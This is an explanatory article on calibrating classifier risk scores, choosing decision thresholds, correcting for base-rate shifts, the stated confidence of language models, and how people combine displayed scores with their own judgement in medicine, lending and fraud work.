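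Some training methods improve a model's ranking but distort its probabilities. The neural network in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit-risk models, was trained with one such method, focal loss, to rank the rarer class better. The resulting system had a calibration error of 0.117, above the study's limit of 0.05, and its scores were consistently off in the low range where most applications fall. The error carried over into the risk band that a loan officer would see.

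Ordinary training can have a similar effect. Guo and colleagues suggest that once a network classifies nearly all of its training cases correctly, it can still reduce its training loss by becoming more confident. In one of their experiments, the share of new images that the network misclassified fell from 29% to 27%, while its probabilities came to fit the true labels less well.

### Three ways to recalibrate

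Recalibration keeps the trained model unchanged and fits a correction to its scores using validation cases, which have known outcomes and were not used in training. Two of the three common methods work on the logit of a score s, which is the logarithm of the odds, z = ln(s / (1 − s)). The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), turns a logit back into a probability.

**Platt scaling** replaces the score with σ(az + b), where z is the score's logit. The analyst chooses the a and b that make the validation outcomes most likely. Multiplying by a stretches or compresses the logits, and adding b shifts them all up or down. If a = 0.5 and b = −0.5, a score of 88% has a logit of 2, which becomes 0.5, a probability of 62%. The method assumes that the true log odds are a linear function of z. With only two numbers to learn, it seldom overfits badly, though ten positive cases among thousands of negatives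 would still leave b uncertain. A more common problem is that the true relationship is not linear.

**Isotonic regression** assumes only that a higher score never means a lower risk. It sorts the validation cases by score and fits a step function that can rise or stay level. Suppose four groups of ten cases, in order of score, contain 1, 3, 2 and 6 positives. The third group's rate is lower than the second's, so the method merges the two and gives both their combined rate of 25%. The first and last groups keep their rates of 10% and 60%. Because it assumes so little, the method overfits easily when data are scarce. If the three highest-scoring validation cases all happen to be positive, every later case that scores as high as they did gets a probability of 100%.

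**Temperature scaling** divides the logit by one number, the temperature T, chosen in the same way as a and b. With two classes, it is Platt scaling with a = 1/T and b = 0. A temperature above 1 pulls scores towards 50%, and fitted temperatures are usually above 1 because neural networks tend to be overconfident, according to *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024). If T = 2, a score of 95% becomes 81% and a score of 5% becomes 19%. The method assumes that the model is equally overconfident everywhere. It rarely overfits, but it cannot move a score of 50%, so it cannot correct a model whose scores are all too high. It also suits rare conditions poorly, since a temperature of 2 would turn a risk of 0.6% into 7.2%.

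With two classes, temperature scaling and Platt scaling with a positive slope keep the cases in the same order, so they cannot improve discrimination. Isotonic regression can create ties but never reverses the order of two cases.

Which method works best depends on the data. Guo and colleagues tested a network on photographs from 100 categories. Temperature scaling cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%, and isotonic regression cut it to 5.0%. An elaborate version of Platt scaling with about 10,000 adjustable numbers raised the ECE to 25.5%, because it had only 5,000 validation images to learn from. On the loan data of Nizri and colleagues, isotonic regression did best, reducing the ECE from 6.4% to 0.6%, while Platt scaling reduced it to 2.5%. Accuracy stayed between 80% and 81% throughout, so a lender that tracked only accuracy would have seen no benefit. These figures don't show whether people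 act differently on calibrated scores.

### The threshold that the costs imply

Suppose a doctor must decide whether to test a patient whose probability of disease is p. Let C_FP be the extra cost of testing a healthy person, compared with leaving that person alone, and C_FN the extra cost of missing a sick person, compared with testing that person. Testing has an expected extra cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, because the patient is healthy with probability 1 − p. Not testing has an expected extra cost of p × C_FN. Testing is better when

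p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

and rearranging gives

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The threshold depends only on how bad one error is relative to the other. If a missed disease is 19 times as bad as a needless test, the threshold for testing is 1 / (1 + 19) = 5%. Among 100 patients with a 5% risk, testing everyone causes 95 needless tests. Testing nobody misses 5 patients, which is as bad as 5 × 19 = 95 needless tests, so the two choices are equally good at 5%.

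A threshold of 50%, which software often uses by default, treats false positives and false negatives as equally bad. Any other threshold implies that one is worse than the other. The credit model in *CredWise* (2026) passes its raw score through a fitted sigmoid and predicts default at 23% or more. That threshold would imply that a missed default is about 3.3 times as costly as wrongly treating a good borrower as a defaulter. The costs can also vary from case to case, as when the loss from a fraud depends on the amount.

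A small calibration error does harm when it puts the predicted risk on the wrong side of the decision threshold. Suppose a model gives 1,000 people a risk of 3%, but 6% of them have the disease. A 5% threshold for testing implies that missing one sick person is as bad as 19 needless tests. With that threshold, the doctor tests none of them and misses 60 sick people, which is as bad as 1,140 needless tests. Testing everyone would have meant 940 needless tests, so the error does harm equal to 200 needless tests. If the true risk had been 3%, testing nobody would have been right, because missing 30 sick people is as bad as 570 needless tests, while testing everyone would have meant 970.

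The gap in that example is three points, which would be excellent as an ECE. A model that gave 30% to patients whose true risk was 60% would have a gap ten times as large, but the doctor would test them either way. A hospital that acts at 5% should therefore check calibration around 5%, because an average over all patients is a poor measure of calibration there.

A hospital doesn't need calibrated scores if it applies one fixed rule and the consequences of errors are the same for every patient. It can look through past cases for the score at which 5% of patients were ill and use that as its threshold, whatever the scale of the score. It does need calibration when the consequences differ between patients, or when a doctor combines the score with other evidence, because then it matters what the other scores mean too.

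Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez point out that a threshold on a calibrated score is the best policy when the decision depends on the score alone. A doctor who has information that the model lacks may be right to test a patient whose predicted risk is 3%, even if the threshold is higher.

Poor calibration can cancel the advantage of a better model. In *Rethinking and Recomputing the Value of Machine Learning Models*, Sayin, Yang and colleagues valued models by the costs and benefits of their predictions in workflows where people handle the low-confidence cases. They found that simple, decades-old models could be worth more than complex ones because they were easier to calibrate.

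### When the base rate differs from the training data

A calibrated model's probabilities can become inaccurate when it is used where the base rate is different. Suppose a hospital trains a model in a specialist clinic, where 20% of patients have a disease, and then uses it for screening, where 2% do. If the model's inputs have the same distribution among sick patients in both places, and likewise among healthy patients, only the starting odds of disease have changed. They were 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25 in the clinic and are 0.02 / 0.98 = 0.0204 in screening, about 0.082 times as large. The hospital should therefore multiply the odds for every score by 0.082. A score of 50%, or odds of 1, then becomes a probability of about 7.5%.

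The assumption may well be false here. Patients in a specialist clinic often have more advanced disease, which is easier to see, so the early cases found in screening may get lower scores than the clinic's cases do. Outcomes from the screening programme itself are a better basis for recalibration once there are enough of them.

Developers sometimes change the base rate on purpose. Fraud is so rare that they may train a model on every fraudulent payment but only a random fraction b of the honest ones, which saves computing time and gives the model a more balanced set to learn from. Removing honest payments multiplies the odds of fraud by 1/b in the training data. The true odds are therefore b times the odds in the model's score s:

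p / (1 − p) = b × s / (1 − s)

Solving for p gives the correction:

p = b·s / (b·s + 1 − s)

If 1,000 of a million payments are fraudulent and the developer keeps 1% of the 999,000 honest ones (b = 0.01), the training set has 1,000 frauds and 9,990 honest payments. The base rate rises from 0.1% to 9.1%. A score of 50% then corresponds to a true probability of 0.005 / (0.005 + 0.5), or about 1%.

| Model's score | Corrected probability |
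|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 8.3% |
| 99% | 49.7% |

An analyst who saw the uncorrected 90% would expect nine frauds in ten alerts and find fewer than one. The error does not change the ranking of payments, so the model can still have a high AUC. The formula is valid only if the developer dropped honest payments at random and the model was calibrated on the reduced data. If the developer has already recalibrated the model on a validation set with the real mix of payments, applying the formula would correct the probabilities twice and make them all far too low.

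### Changed inputs and hidden subgroups

A change in the inputs is harder to correct than a change in the base rate, because no formula describes it in advance. A hospital may buy a new scanner, a bank may start recording household income in a field that used to hold personal income, or fraudsters may adopt a new method. The sepsis alarm that failed during the pandemic faced a changed mix of patients. Recalibration methods assume that new cases resemble the validation cases, so an earlier recalibration may fail at the same time as the model.

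*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* reports that small random changes to its credit model's inputs moved the predictions by 7.8 percentage points on average and by as much as 33 points. A shift of that size could move an applicant across many decision thresholds.

A model's probabilities can also be wrong for subgroups from the start, even when they are right overall. Suppose a model gives 1,000 patients a risk of 4%, and 40 of them have the disease, so the point lies exactly on the diagonal of a reliability diagram. But the disease affects 20 of the 800 patients under 60 (2.5%) and 20 of the 200 older patients (10%). With a threshold of 5% for testing, the doctor tests nobody, but should have tested all 200 older patients.

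The obvious remedy is to draw a reliability diagram for each group. A stricter standard, called multicalibration, requires scores to be approximately calibrated within each of many groups, which may overlap, such as women, people over 60 and women over 60. Checking calibration in small groups is difficult because they contain little data. If 20 of 200 patients are positive, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 15%, and the range widens as groups get smaller. Analysts also have to decide which groups to check. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, unusually, group cases by how confident the human decision-maker already is, because a score can be right on average and still wrong among the patients the doctor is worried about.

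### Uncertain outcomes and unfamiliar cases

A risk of 30% can reflect two situations. A lender may have seen 10,000 similar borrowers, of whom 3,000 defaulted. The lender knows the default rate to within about one percentage point, but whether this borrower will default depends on events that the application doesn't record, such as a future illness or lost job. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty. Alternatively, the lender may have seen only ten similar borrowers, of whom three defaulted. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%, and the main problem is epistemic uncertainty, which here comes from having too little data.

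More training data reduces uncertainty due to limited knowledge but does little about uncertainty in the outcome itself. More information about the individual can reduce either kind, so the boundary between them depends on the model's inputs. A loan officer who knows that a borrower's employer is closing may be able to predict a default that looks like bad luck from the application form.

If the lender has to decide at once, the distinction does not change the choice, because expected cost depends only on the average probability, which is 30% in both situations. The distinction matters when the lender can wait, seek advice or send the case to a specialist. A specialist who knows this type of borrower might move the estimate far from 30% in the unfamiliar case, but general experience would add almost nothing to the 10,000 records in the familiar one. The lender therefore needs more than a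 single probability to decide which case is worth the specialist's time.

Training several models on different samples of the data and comparing their scores for the same case can help show how uncertain a prediction is. Scores of 29%, 30%, 30%, 30% and 31% average 30%, and so do 5%, 10%, 20%, 45% and 70%, but the spread in the second set shows that the data are not enough to determine the score. Disagreement is stronger evidence that a score is unreliable than agreement is that it is reliable, because models trained on similar data can make the same mistakes. A model may give an unfamiliar case a score of 99% rather than 50%, and recalibration won't reveal the error if the validation set has no such cases. Checking separately whether the case resembles the training data can help.

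### The confidence that language models state

A large language model (LLM), such as the one behind ChatGPT, can act as a classifier if a user asks it to choose a label and give a confidence rating as a number. That number is one of several possible confidence scores. Another comes from the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible next words, or tokens. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that either score can be well calibrated when the other is not.

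In medicine, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, put 500 four-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams to five models.

| Model | Correct answers | Average stated confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 80.9% | 4.0% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 90.9% | 11.9% |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 75.0% | 90.8% | 17.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 70.6% | 90.1% | 19.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.8% | 98.7% | 48.9% |

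Four of the five models had an average stated confidence of 90% or more, but their accuracy ranged from 50% to 78%. Only GPT-5's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The researchers also replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5 still chose one of the wrong answers 81% of the time, and its average confidence fell only to 69%. LLaMA-3's stated confidence averaged 97%, but its token probabilities for the options it chose averaged 28%.

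That second test may be a little unfair, since the question still contained all the necessary information and only the right answer was missing from the choices. A person used to exams might also pick the closest option. The models are not recent, and exam questions are tidier than real patients' cases.

Newer models vary widely. ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models on 200 general questions, some of them practically unanswerable. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, 0.103, about the same as the 0.105 of the one person who took the test. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random with a stated confidence of 25%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the more recent models, came last with 0.367. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that models were overconfident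 on average, most of all on hard tasks, and somewhat underconfident on the easiest.

Overconfidence also affects models that answer questions about medical images. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) found it in every general-purpose model it tested, and larger models were no better. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) used additional training to make the confidence such models state more meaningful.

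Evidence from finance is thinner. In *Automated Analysis of Sustainability Reports* (2025), models sorted companies' activities into categories under EU rules, and the ECE of their stated confidence reached 68%. In a task closer to lending, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues asked three small LLMs for the probability that a borrower would repay in full (*Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, 2025). They compared the LLMs with a conventional model on measures of discrimination, which cannot show whether about 80% of borrowers given an 80% probability of repaying actually repay. They advised against relying on LLMs alone for this kind of prediction.

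A model's stated confidence can still be useful. In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026), a study of automated marking, it was better calibrated than the alternatives tested, although its expected calibration error was still 14% for large models. Stated confidence can also help rank cases even when the probabilities themselves are badly wrong. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra gave itself an average 62% chance of settling open mathematical problems and settled 10%, yet the AUC of its estimates was 0.71. The gap was probably exaggerated because the model had picked problems it thought it had at least an even chance of settling, and selecting problems this way favours overestimates.

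In *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, Sun, Sun and Geng (2026) examined whether the confidence an LLM states is fine-grained enough for setting a decision threshold. They tested nine LLMs on yes/no questions, including 890 from biomedical research. When converted into a probability of "yes", stated confidence ranked cases well for most models. However, in the typical test the model used only six levels of confidence, and 58% of the cases shared the most common one. Asking for three decimal places made the ranking worse in all six tests where the researchers tried it. Token probabilities gave finer scores but were available for only two of the nine models.

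In these tests, 62% to 66% of the answers were positive, but a fraud or screening service would have to separate risks of 1%, 3% and 5%, and six levels may not be enough for that. Having only six levels does make recalibration easy. The service can collect cases with known outcomes, calculate the share of positives at each level and display that share instead of the model's number. But if the share is 2% at one level and 15% at the next, the service cannot separate patients just below a 5% threshold from those just above it.

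## How people respond to a displayed score

When a calibrated score is the only evidence, comparing it with a threshold is enough to make the decision. A person who makes the final decision usually also has their own opinion, and combines it with the score. They can do this badly even when they are sensible and the score is accurate.

### How a calibrated score can mislead

In Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez's simple model of the decision, a doctor examines a patient and forms a degree of confidence, h, that the patient has a disease. The doctor then sees the classifier's risk score, b, and decides whether to treat. The doctor may have information that the classifier lacks, so h and b can differ for good reasons. Since people seem to distinguish only a few levels of confidence, h might be just "low" or "high".

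Their central assumption is that the doctor is consistent. If she would treat a patient at a given level of her own confidence and a given score, she would also treat any patient for whom both are at least as high. They call such a policy monotone and argue that a rational person would follow one. They then prove that in some cases every monotone policy is worse than the best available policy, even though the score is perfectly calibrated and the doctor's confidence is a reasonable guide.

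In an invented example, the score is either 0.4 or 0.6, the doctor's confidence is either low or high, and the four combinations are equally common. Treating a healthy patient does 3 units of harm and leaving a sick one untreated does 2, so the threshold for treatment is 3 / (3 + 2) = 0.6.

| Score | Doctor's confidence | True chance of disease | Net benefit of treating 100 such patients |
|---|---|---|---|
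| 0.4 | Low | 0.10 | −250 |
| 0.6 | Low | 0.65 | +25 |
| 0.4 | High | 0.70 | +50 |
| 0.6 | High | 0.55 | −25 |

The score is calibrated, because 0.10 and 0.70 average 0.4, and 0.65 and 0.55 average 0.6. The doctor's confidence is also informative, because 62.5% of the patients she is confident have the disease do have it, against 37.5% of the others. But the best policy treats only the patients in the two middle rows, for a benefit of 75 units per 400 patients. Under that policy, a confident doctor treats at a score of 0.4 but not at 0.6, which would seem unreasonable to anyone who hasn't seen the table. A monotone policy that treats anybody must treat the patients with a score of 0.6 and a confident doctor. The best such policy treats everyone outside the top row and gains 50 units, a third less than the best policy overall.

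A pattern like this could arise if the doctor and the classifier both mistake some harmless scars for disease. The patients both flag would then include many with scars. A doctor who is worried despite a low score may have noticed something missing from the classifier's data.

A better classifier would not necessarily help, because the proof also covers a score that equals the true probability given everything in the classifier's data. The problem arises because calibration averages over patients about whom the doctor has different levels of confidence. One could object to the word "rational", since a doctor who knew the true probabilities would be foolish to stay consistent. But to learn them, she would need the outcomes of many patients at every combination of score and confidence.

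### Scores that fit the person's confidence

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose a further requirement, human alignment. A score is human-aligned if the true chance never falls when the score and the person's confidence both rise or stay level:

P(Y = 1 | h, b) ≤ P(Y = 1 | h′, b′) whenever h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′

The example breaks this rule twice. When the doctor is confident, the chance of disease falls from 70% to 55% as the score rises from 0.4 to 0.6. When the score is 0.6, the chance falls from 65% to 55% as her confidence rises. The larger drop, 15 percentage points, is the maximum alignment error.

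If a score is perfectly aligned, some monotone policy is optimal. If it is slightly misaligned, the best monotone policy falls short of the optimum by at most an amount proportional to the misalignment. This bound can be very loose. In the example, it allows a loss of nearly 1 unit per patient, while the actual loss is about 0.06.

Multicalibration ensures alignment if cases are grouped by the person's level of confidence. In the example, when the doctor's confidence is low, the software would display 10% instead of 40% and 65% instead of 60%. When her confidence is high, it would display 70% instead of 40% and 55% instead of 60%. The best policy is then to treat whenever the displayed number is above 60%, and this policy is monotone. A simple way to multicalibrate is to split past cases by the person's confidence, divide each group by score into bins of equal size, and display the share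 of positives in each bin.

To display a score that takes account of the doctor's opinion, the software must ask for her confidence before it shows the number, and the hospital needs enough past cases at every level of confidence. If she then saw 55% and raised it slightly because she was worried, she would be counting her worry twice, because the score already reflects it.

To test the theory, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez analysed 15,063 predictions by 471 Americans on four tasks: dating paintings, recognising cities, detecting sarcasm and guessing from census data whether somebody earned over $50,000. Participants gave an answer and a confidence level, saw advice and could then revise both. Whatever they had thought at first, they moved further towards the advice when its stated confidence was higher, which fits the assumption of monotone behaviour. Alignment was nearly perfect for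 the cities task, the only one in which people with advice did better than the advice alone. Alignment was worst for the census task, with a maximum alignment error of 30 points. People's AUC on that task rose from 0.773 to 0.799 with advice, but the advice alone scored 0.800. The four tasks differ in many ways besides alignment, and the researchers urged caution about the result.

*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) reports an experiment that varied alignment within one task, a card game with 703 players. In each of 24 rounds, players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed the colour of a card drawn from the pile, saw a model's probability that it was red, and could change their guess. The model was perfectly calibrated for three groups of about 100 players, and the researchers changed its alignment by biasing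 which cards the players saw. When a player's first guess was not the best one, the final guess was the best one at least 15 percentage points more often in the two better-aligned groups than in the third.

A fourth group saw the same biased cards as the worst-aligned group, but with scores recalibrated for each level of player confidence. This cut the maximum alignment error from 20 points to 12 but improved final guesses by only about 2 points. This comparison is more relevant to a hospital or bank because it changed only the displayed score, while the comparison that found a larger effect also changed what the players knew. The researchers expect finer recalibration to help more, which is plausible, but nobody has yet shown this with doctors or loan officers.

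Alignment may also make it easier to learn to use a score well. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, show that with a perfectly aligned score, the best policy uses one threshold on the score for each level of the person's confidence. With three levels of confidence and eight possible scores, someone would have to learn three thresholds rather than the right action for each of 24 combinations. Over T decisions, the unavoidable loss from learning grows in general at least as fast as √(|H| × |B| × T), where |H| and |B| are the numbers of confidence levels and scores. With perfect alignment, their algorithm's loss grows no faster than √(|H| × T × log T), regardless of the number of scores. The result assumes that the person always finds out what the right decision was, but a lender never finds this out about an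 applicant it refuses.

### Correcting for how people perceive probabilities

People may also misjudge the displayed number itself. According to prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed, people act as if small probabilities were larger than they are and large ones smaller. A standard formula for the perceived probability is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

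where a smaller γ means more distortion. Nizri and colleagues used γ = 0.71, an estimate for Americans from an international survey. With that value, 10% feels like 17% and 90% feels like 79%. They proposed running the formula backwards, so that the number people perceive is the calibrated one. To leave an impression of 80%, the software would have to display about 91%, and to leave an impression of 20%, about 14%.

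They tested the idea in two online experiments. In one, 150 people imagined planning an outdoor activity, saw a probability of rain and rated how likely they were to cancel. In the other, 175 people did the loan task described earlier, with a small bonus or penalty depending on whether the borrower repaid. Each person worked through 20 cases with one of five displays: the raw score, the calibrated score, either of these with the perceptual correction, or corrected scores paired with random outcomes.

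Calibration alone hardly changed the correlation between people's ratings and the displayed numbers, which rose marginally for rain and fell slightly for loans. Correcting the calibrated score for perception raised the correlation significantly in both experiments, although for loans the result was not significantly better than correcting the uncalibrated score. People said they trusted the model least when they saw the display with random outcomes, and their reported trust did not differ significantly among the other displays.

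Part of the rise in correlation might come from the correction pushing numbers towards 0% and 100%. More widely spread numbers usually correlate better with noisy ratings, even if people respond to them in the same way. The spread cannot explain the whole rise, because the display with random outcomes had an equally wide spread and a lower correlation. But the people who saw that display also learned from the outcomes that the numbers were worthless, so the comparison does not show how much the spread contributed.

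### Whether closer agreement means better decisions

People's decisions can correlate more closely with a model's scores without getting better. Suppose a person and a model each judge 1,000 cases with two possible answers. The model is right in 800 and the person in 700. Both are right in 600, only the model in 200, only the person in 100, and neither in 100.

If the person switches to the model's answer in a share s of their disagreements, without any sense of who is right, the expected number of correct decisions is

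600 + 200s + 100(1 − s) = 700 + 100s

Following the model more often therefore raises accuracy, but never above the model's own 800. If the person were the better judge, doing so would lower accuracy. The pair can do better than either alone, which is called complementarity, only if the person switches to the model's answer more readily when the model is right than when it is wrong.

Overstated confidence can improve results by making people change their answers more often. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, used the same four tasks, which involved paintings, cities, sarcasm and incomes. They first gave people advice with roughly calibrated confidence, and people changed their answers only about half the time. They then trained a small neural network to predict these reactions and used it to find the distortion of the advice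 that should make people's final answers most accurate. The distortion never changed the recommended answer but made even weak advice appear fairly confident.

In new experiments with 50 people per task, the overstated advice raised accuracy in nearly every task. Among British participants, it raised final accuracy by 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 for cities, compared with the original advice. The advice was better than the average participant in all four tasks, so almost anything that made people follow it more would have helped. For paintings, it was right 90% of the time, against 64% for people on their own. The "AI" advice was the average answer of earlier participants, and no experts took part. The network also predicted that people would be most likely to change their response when the advice was confident and wrong, so overstating confidence is dangerous where the model's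 errors have serious consequences.

Showing people accurate confidence scores can help them judge when to rely on a model without improving their decisions. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 people to predict incomes from census data. After 20 practice cases, each person judged 40 more, spread evenly over the model's confidence levels, and chose between their own answer and the model's. Only some saw the model's confidence, in terms such as "correct 9 times out of 10". They chose the model's answer more often when its confidence was above 80%, as they should have, while the others relied on the model about equally at every level.

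Yet final accuracy did not change significantly. On their own, the participants were right 65% of the time and the model was right 75% of the time. When the model was confident, people mostly agreed with it anyway, and when it was unsure, their own answers were no better. In some conditions the researchers withheld marital status, the most informative fact, from the model and told participants that they had this extra information. This did not significantly change how often people chose the model, perhaps because the weaker model was nearly as accurate. With nine people in each of eight conditions, the experiment could have missed a modest improvement. Still, its explanation for the unchanged accuracy makes sense, because to improve on the model, a person must be right in some of the cases where it is wrong and must also recognise those cases.

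### Whether it is honest to shift the number

Nizri et al. and Vodrahalli et al. both change the displayed number to influence what people do. A reasonable defence is that if people act on 90% as though it were 79%, they get the right impression of a true 79% only when shown 90%.

The defence works only for someone who distorts probabilities by the average amount and uses the number for nothing else. A loan officer with statistical training may take the number literally. A doctor may repeat it to a patient, and an auditor may compare it with outcomes and find that cases displayed as 91% turn out positive 80% of the time. Regular users could notice the same discrepancy and might then discount the numbers or stop believing them. Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their method can mislead the user, and say that it is not currently suitable for practical use. The EU's AI Act also expects the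 people who oversee a high-risk system to be able to interpret its output, which is difficult if they haven't been told that a displayed 91% means 80%.

Recalibrating for the person's own confidence does not raise this problem, because the displayed score is still a true frequency. When the software shows 70% to a doctor who is worried about a patient, about 70% of such patients have the disease. A doctor with a different level of worry may see a different score for the same patient.

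### When people's confidence moves towards the model's

In the theory of human alignment, a person's confidence exists before the score appears. Over a series of cases, the model may influence that confidence too. *As Confidence Aligns* describes an experiment in which 270 people predicted incomes in three rounds of 40 cases. They worked alone in the first round, saw a model's answers and confidence in the second, and worked alone again in the third. In every case, they stated their own confidence before seeing any output from the model. The model's confidence averaged 80.4% and its accuracy in the second round was 80%, while the participants were right about 64% of the time.

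In the second round, participants' average confidence moved closer to the model's, and it stayed closer in the third, after the model was removed. Telling participants after each case whether they had been right weakened the effect. The effect did not differ significantly whether the model advised participants, shared the decision with them or decided alone while they watched. No group did all three rounds without a model, so practice may account for part of the change. But growing confidence does not fully explain the change, because some participants who started out more confident than the model became less confident.

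This convergence can do harm, and it is different from human alignment despite the similar name. In the second round, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but still less confident than the model, so moving towards the model's confidence took them further from their own accuracy. Participants' confidence was weakly correlated with their accuracy in the first round (0.17), but the correlation was no longer detectable in later rounds. When the model was an adviser, participants with worse-calibrated confidence more often failed to take its correct advice.

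If this happens at work, it undermines recalibration based on the person's confidence. A hospital might fit its display to what a doctor meant by "high confidence" in the first month with the software, then find that the doctor means something else by it a year later. It would have to collect new data as the doctor's meaning changed. Feedback on outcomes might slow the drift, but doctors and lenders often wait months or years for it.

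### Automation bias and undue rejection

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine against other evidence. A doctor shows it by treating a patient because of a high score even though a test result in the file rules out the disease. People can also show it by skipping a check because no alarm has gone off. Following a wrong suggestion does not by itself show automation bias. A fraud analyst who sees only the data the model used, and approves a payment it wrongly scored as safe, may have made the best decision available.

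Undue rejection is the opposite error, in which a person rejects a suggestion from a model that is more likely to be right than they are. One cause is algorithm aversion. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which people stopped trusting an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. Another cause is misjudging how much new information the model provides. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a radiology study in which readers gave the model's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own judgement. If the reader and the model are both reacting to the same shadow on a scan, the model's agreement is weaker evidence than an independent opinion would be.

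The same person can make both errors, and measures against one can encourage the other. Telling staff to question the software should reduce automation bias, but it will probably also make them reject more good advice. In the example of 1,000 cases, a person who accepts the model's answer in 90% of the 200 cases that only the model gets right will get the other 20 wrong. To do better than the model alone, that person must reject its answer in more than 20 of the 100 cases that only the person gets right. If they accept the model's answer in only 80% of the 200 cases, they must reject it in more than 40 of the 100.

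### When a person and a model beat the better of the two

Experiments broadly support this reasoning. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two average scores by the spread of individual scores so that results from different tasks can be compared. Researchers usually consider a g of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

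People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The second result depended strongly on which one that was:

| Comparison with the better of the two | Average effect (g) |
|---|---|
| All experiments | −0.23 |
| People better than AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 |
| Tasks of choosing between options | −0.27 |
| Tasks of creating something | +0.19 |

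The figure for creative tasks was not clearly different from zero. It is also less relevant here, because classifiers in hospitals, banks and payment firms help people choose between options.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the pattern with an experiment that used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was 73% accurate, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. In identifying birds, the AI alone was again 73% accurate, but people alone were 81% accurate and people with the AI 90%. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. This ability matters because in over 95% of the systems they analysed, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

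Whether the AI displayed its confidence made no significant difference on average. The experiments did not separate calibrated scores from uncalibrated ones, or aligned scores from misaligned ones, so this result doesn't show that confidence scores are useless. But it suggests that adding a percentage to the screen is unlikely to fix a human-AI combination that performs poorly.

Results varied widely between experiments, and the researchers could not explain most of the variation. The participants ranged from doctors to students and online workers, and the tasks were those that researchers had chosen to study. Comparing a person using a model with the better of the person or the model alone also sets a high standard. That comparison suits a bank that could let its model decide alone, but a hospital where law or policy requires a doctor to decide may care more about whether the doctor does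 better with the model than without it. On that measure, the average result was clearly positive.

A reply from December 2025, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argues that this research neglects how people learn and therefore underestimates what combinations could achieve. The objection has some merit, since Vodrahalli and colleagues gave participants no feedback on individual questions, while a fraud analyst may use the same software for years. But Zhang and colleagues told participants the right answer after each of 60 cases and still found no gain in accuracy from showing the model's confidence. Learning probably requires both feedback and something to learn, such as a type of case in which the model tends to fail and the person does not.

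The same pattern appears with newer AI. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated and regularly updated successor to the 2024 analysis, estimates that people working with AI outperform people alone by g = 0.53, based on 1,955 results. Only 171 of these results also include a test of the AI alone, and in them the combination did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35. The earlier estimate of this loss, 0.23, is within the new estimate's margin of error, so it is not clear that the losses have grown.

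### What override rates leave out

Managers who want to know whether staff use a model well often look at the override rate, the share of its recommendations that people reject. It is easy to calculate, and an extreme value can be a useful warning. A rate of zero over thousands of cases suggests that staff are accepting recommendations without judging them. Between the extremes, it is a poor measure of appropriate reliance, which means following the model when it is more likely than the person to be right and overriding it when it is not.

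Suppose two analysts each work through the 1,000 cases from the earlier example, in which the model alone would get 800 right.

| | Analyst A | Analyst B |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the model's answer when only the model is right (200 cases) | 160 | 180 |
| Keeps own answer when only the analyst is right (100 cases) | 20 | 40 |
| Total overrides | 60 | 60 |
| Correct final decisions | 780 | 820 |

Analysts A and B both override the model in 6% of cases, but A's overrides make the results worse and B's make them better. A manager who set a target of fewer overrides would push both towards 800, which would improve A's results but lose the benefit of B's knowledge.

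Another problem with agreement rates is that people often agree with a model by coincidence. In *As Confidence Aligns*, participants who had the model as an adviser gave the same final answer as the model in 88% of cases, but in 69% they had already given that answer before they saw its advice. Zhang and colleagues therefore prefer the switch percentage, which is how often people switch to the model's answer when they initially disagreed with it. This is a better measure of the model's influence, but it doesn't distinguish between the two analysts above either, because both switch in 80% of their disagreements.

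To separate over-reliance from under-reliance, an employer needs the person's first answer, the model's answer, the final decision and the outcome. *As Confidence Aligns* defines over-reliance as the share of cases in which the person was right at first, the model was wrong and the final decision was wrong. Under-reliance is the share in which the person was wrong at first, the model was right and the final decision was still wrong. Analyst A has 8% over-reliance and 4% under-reliance, and Analyst B has 6% and 2%.

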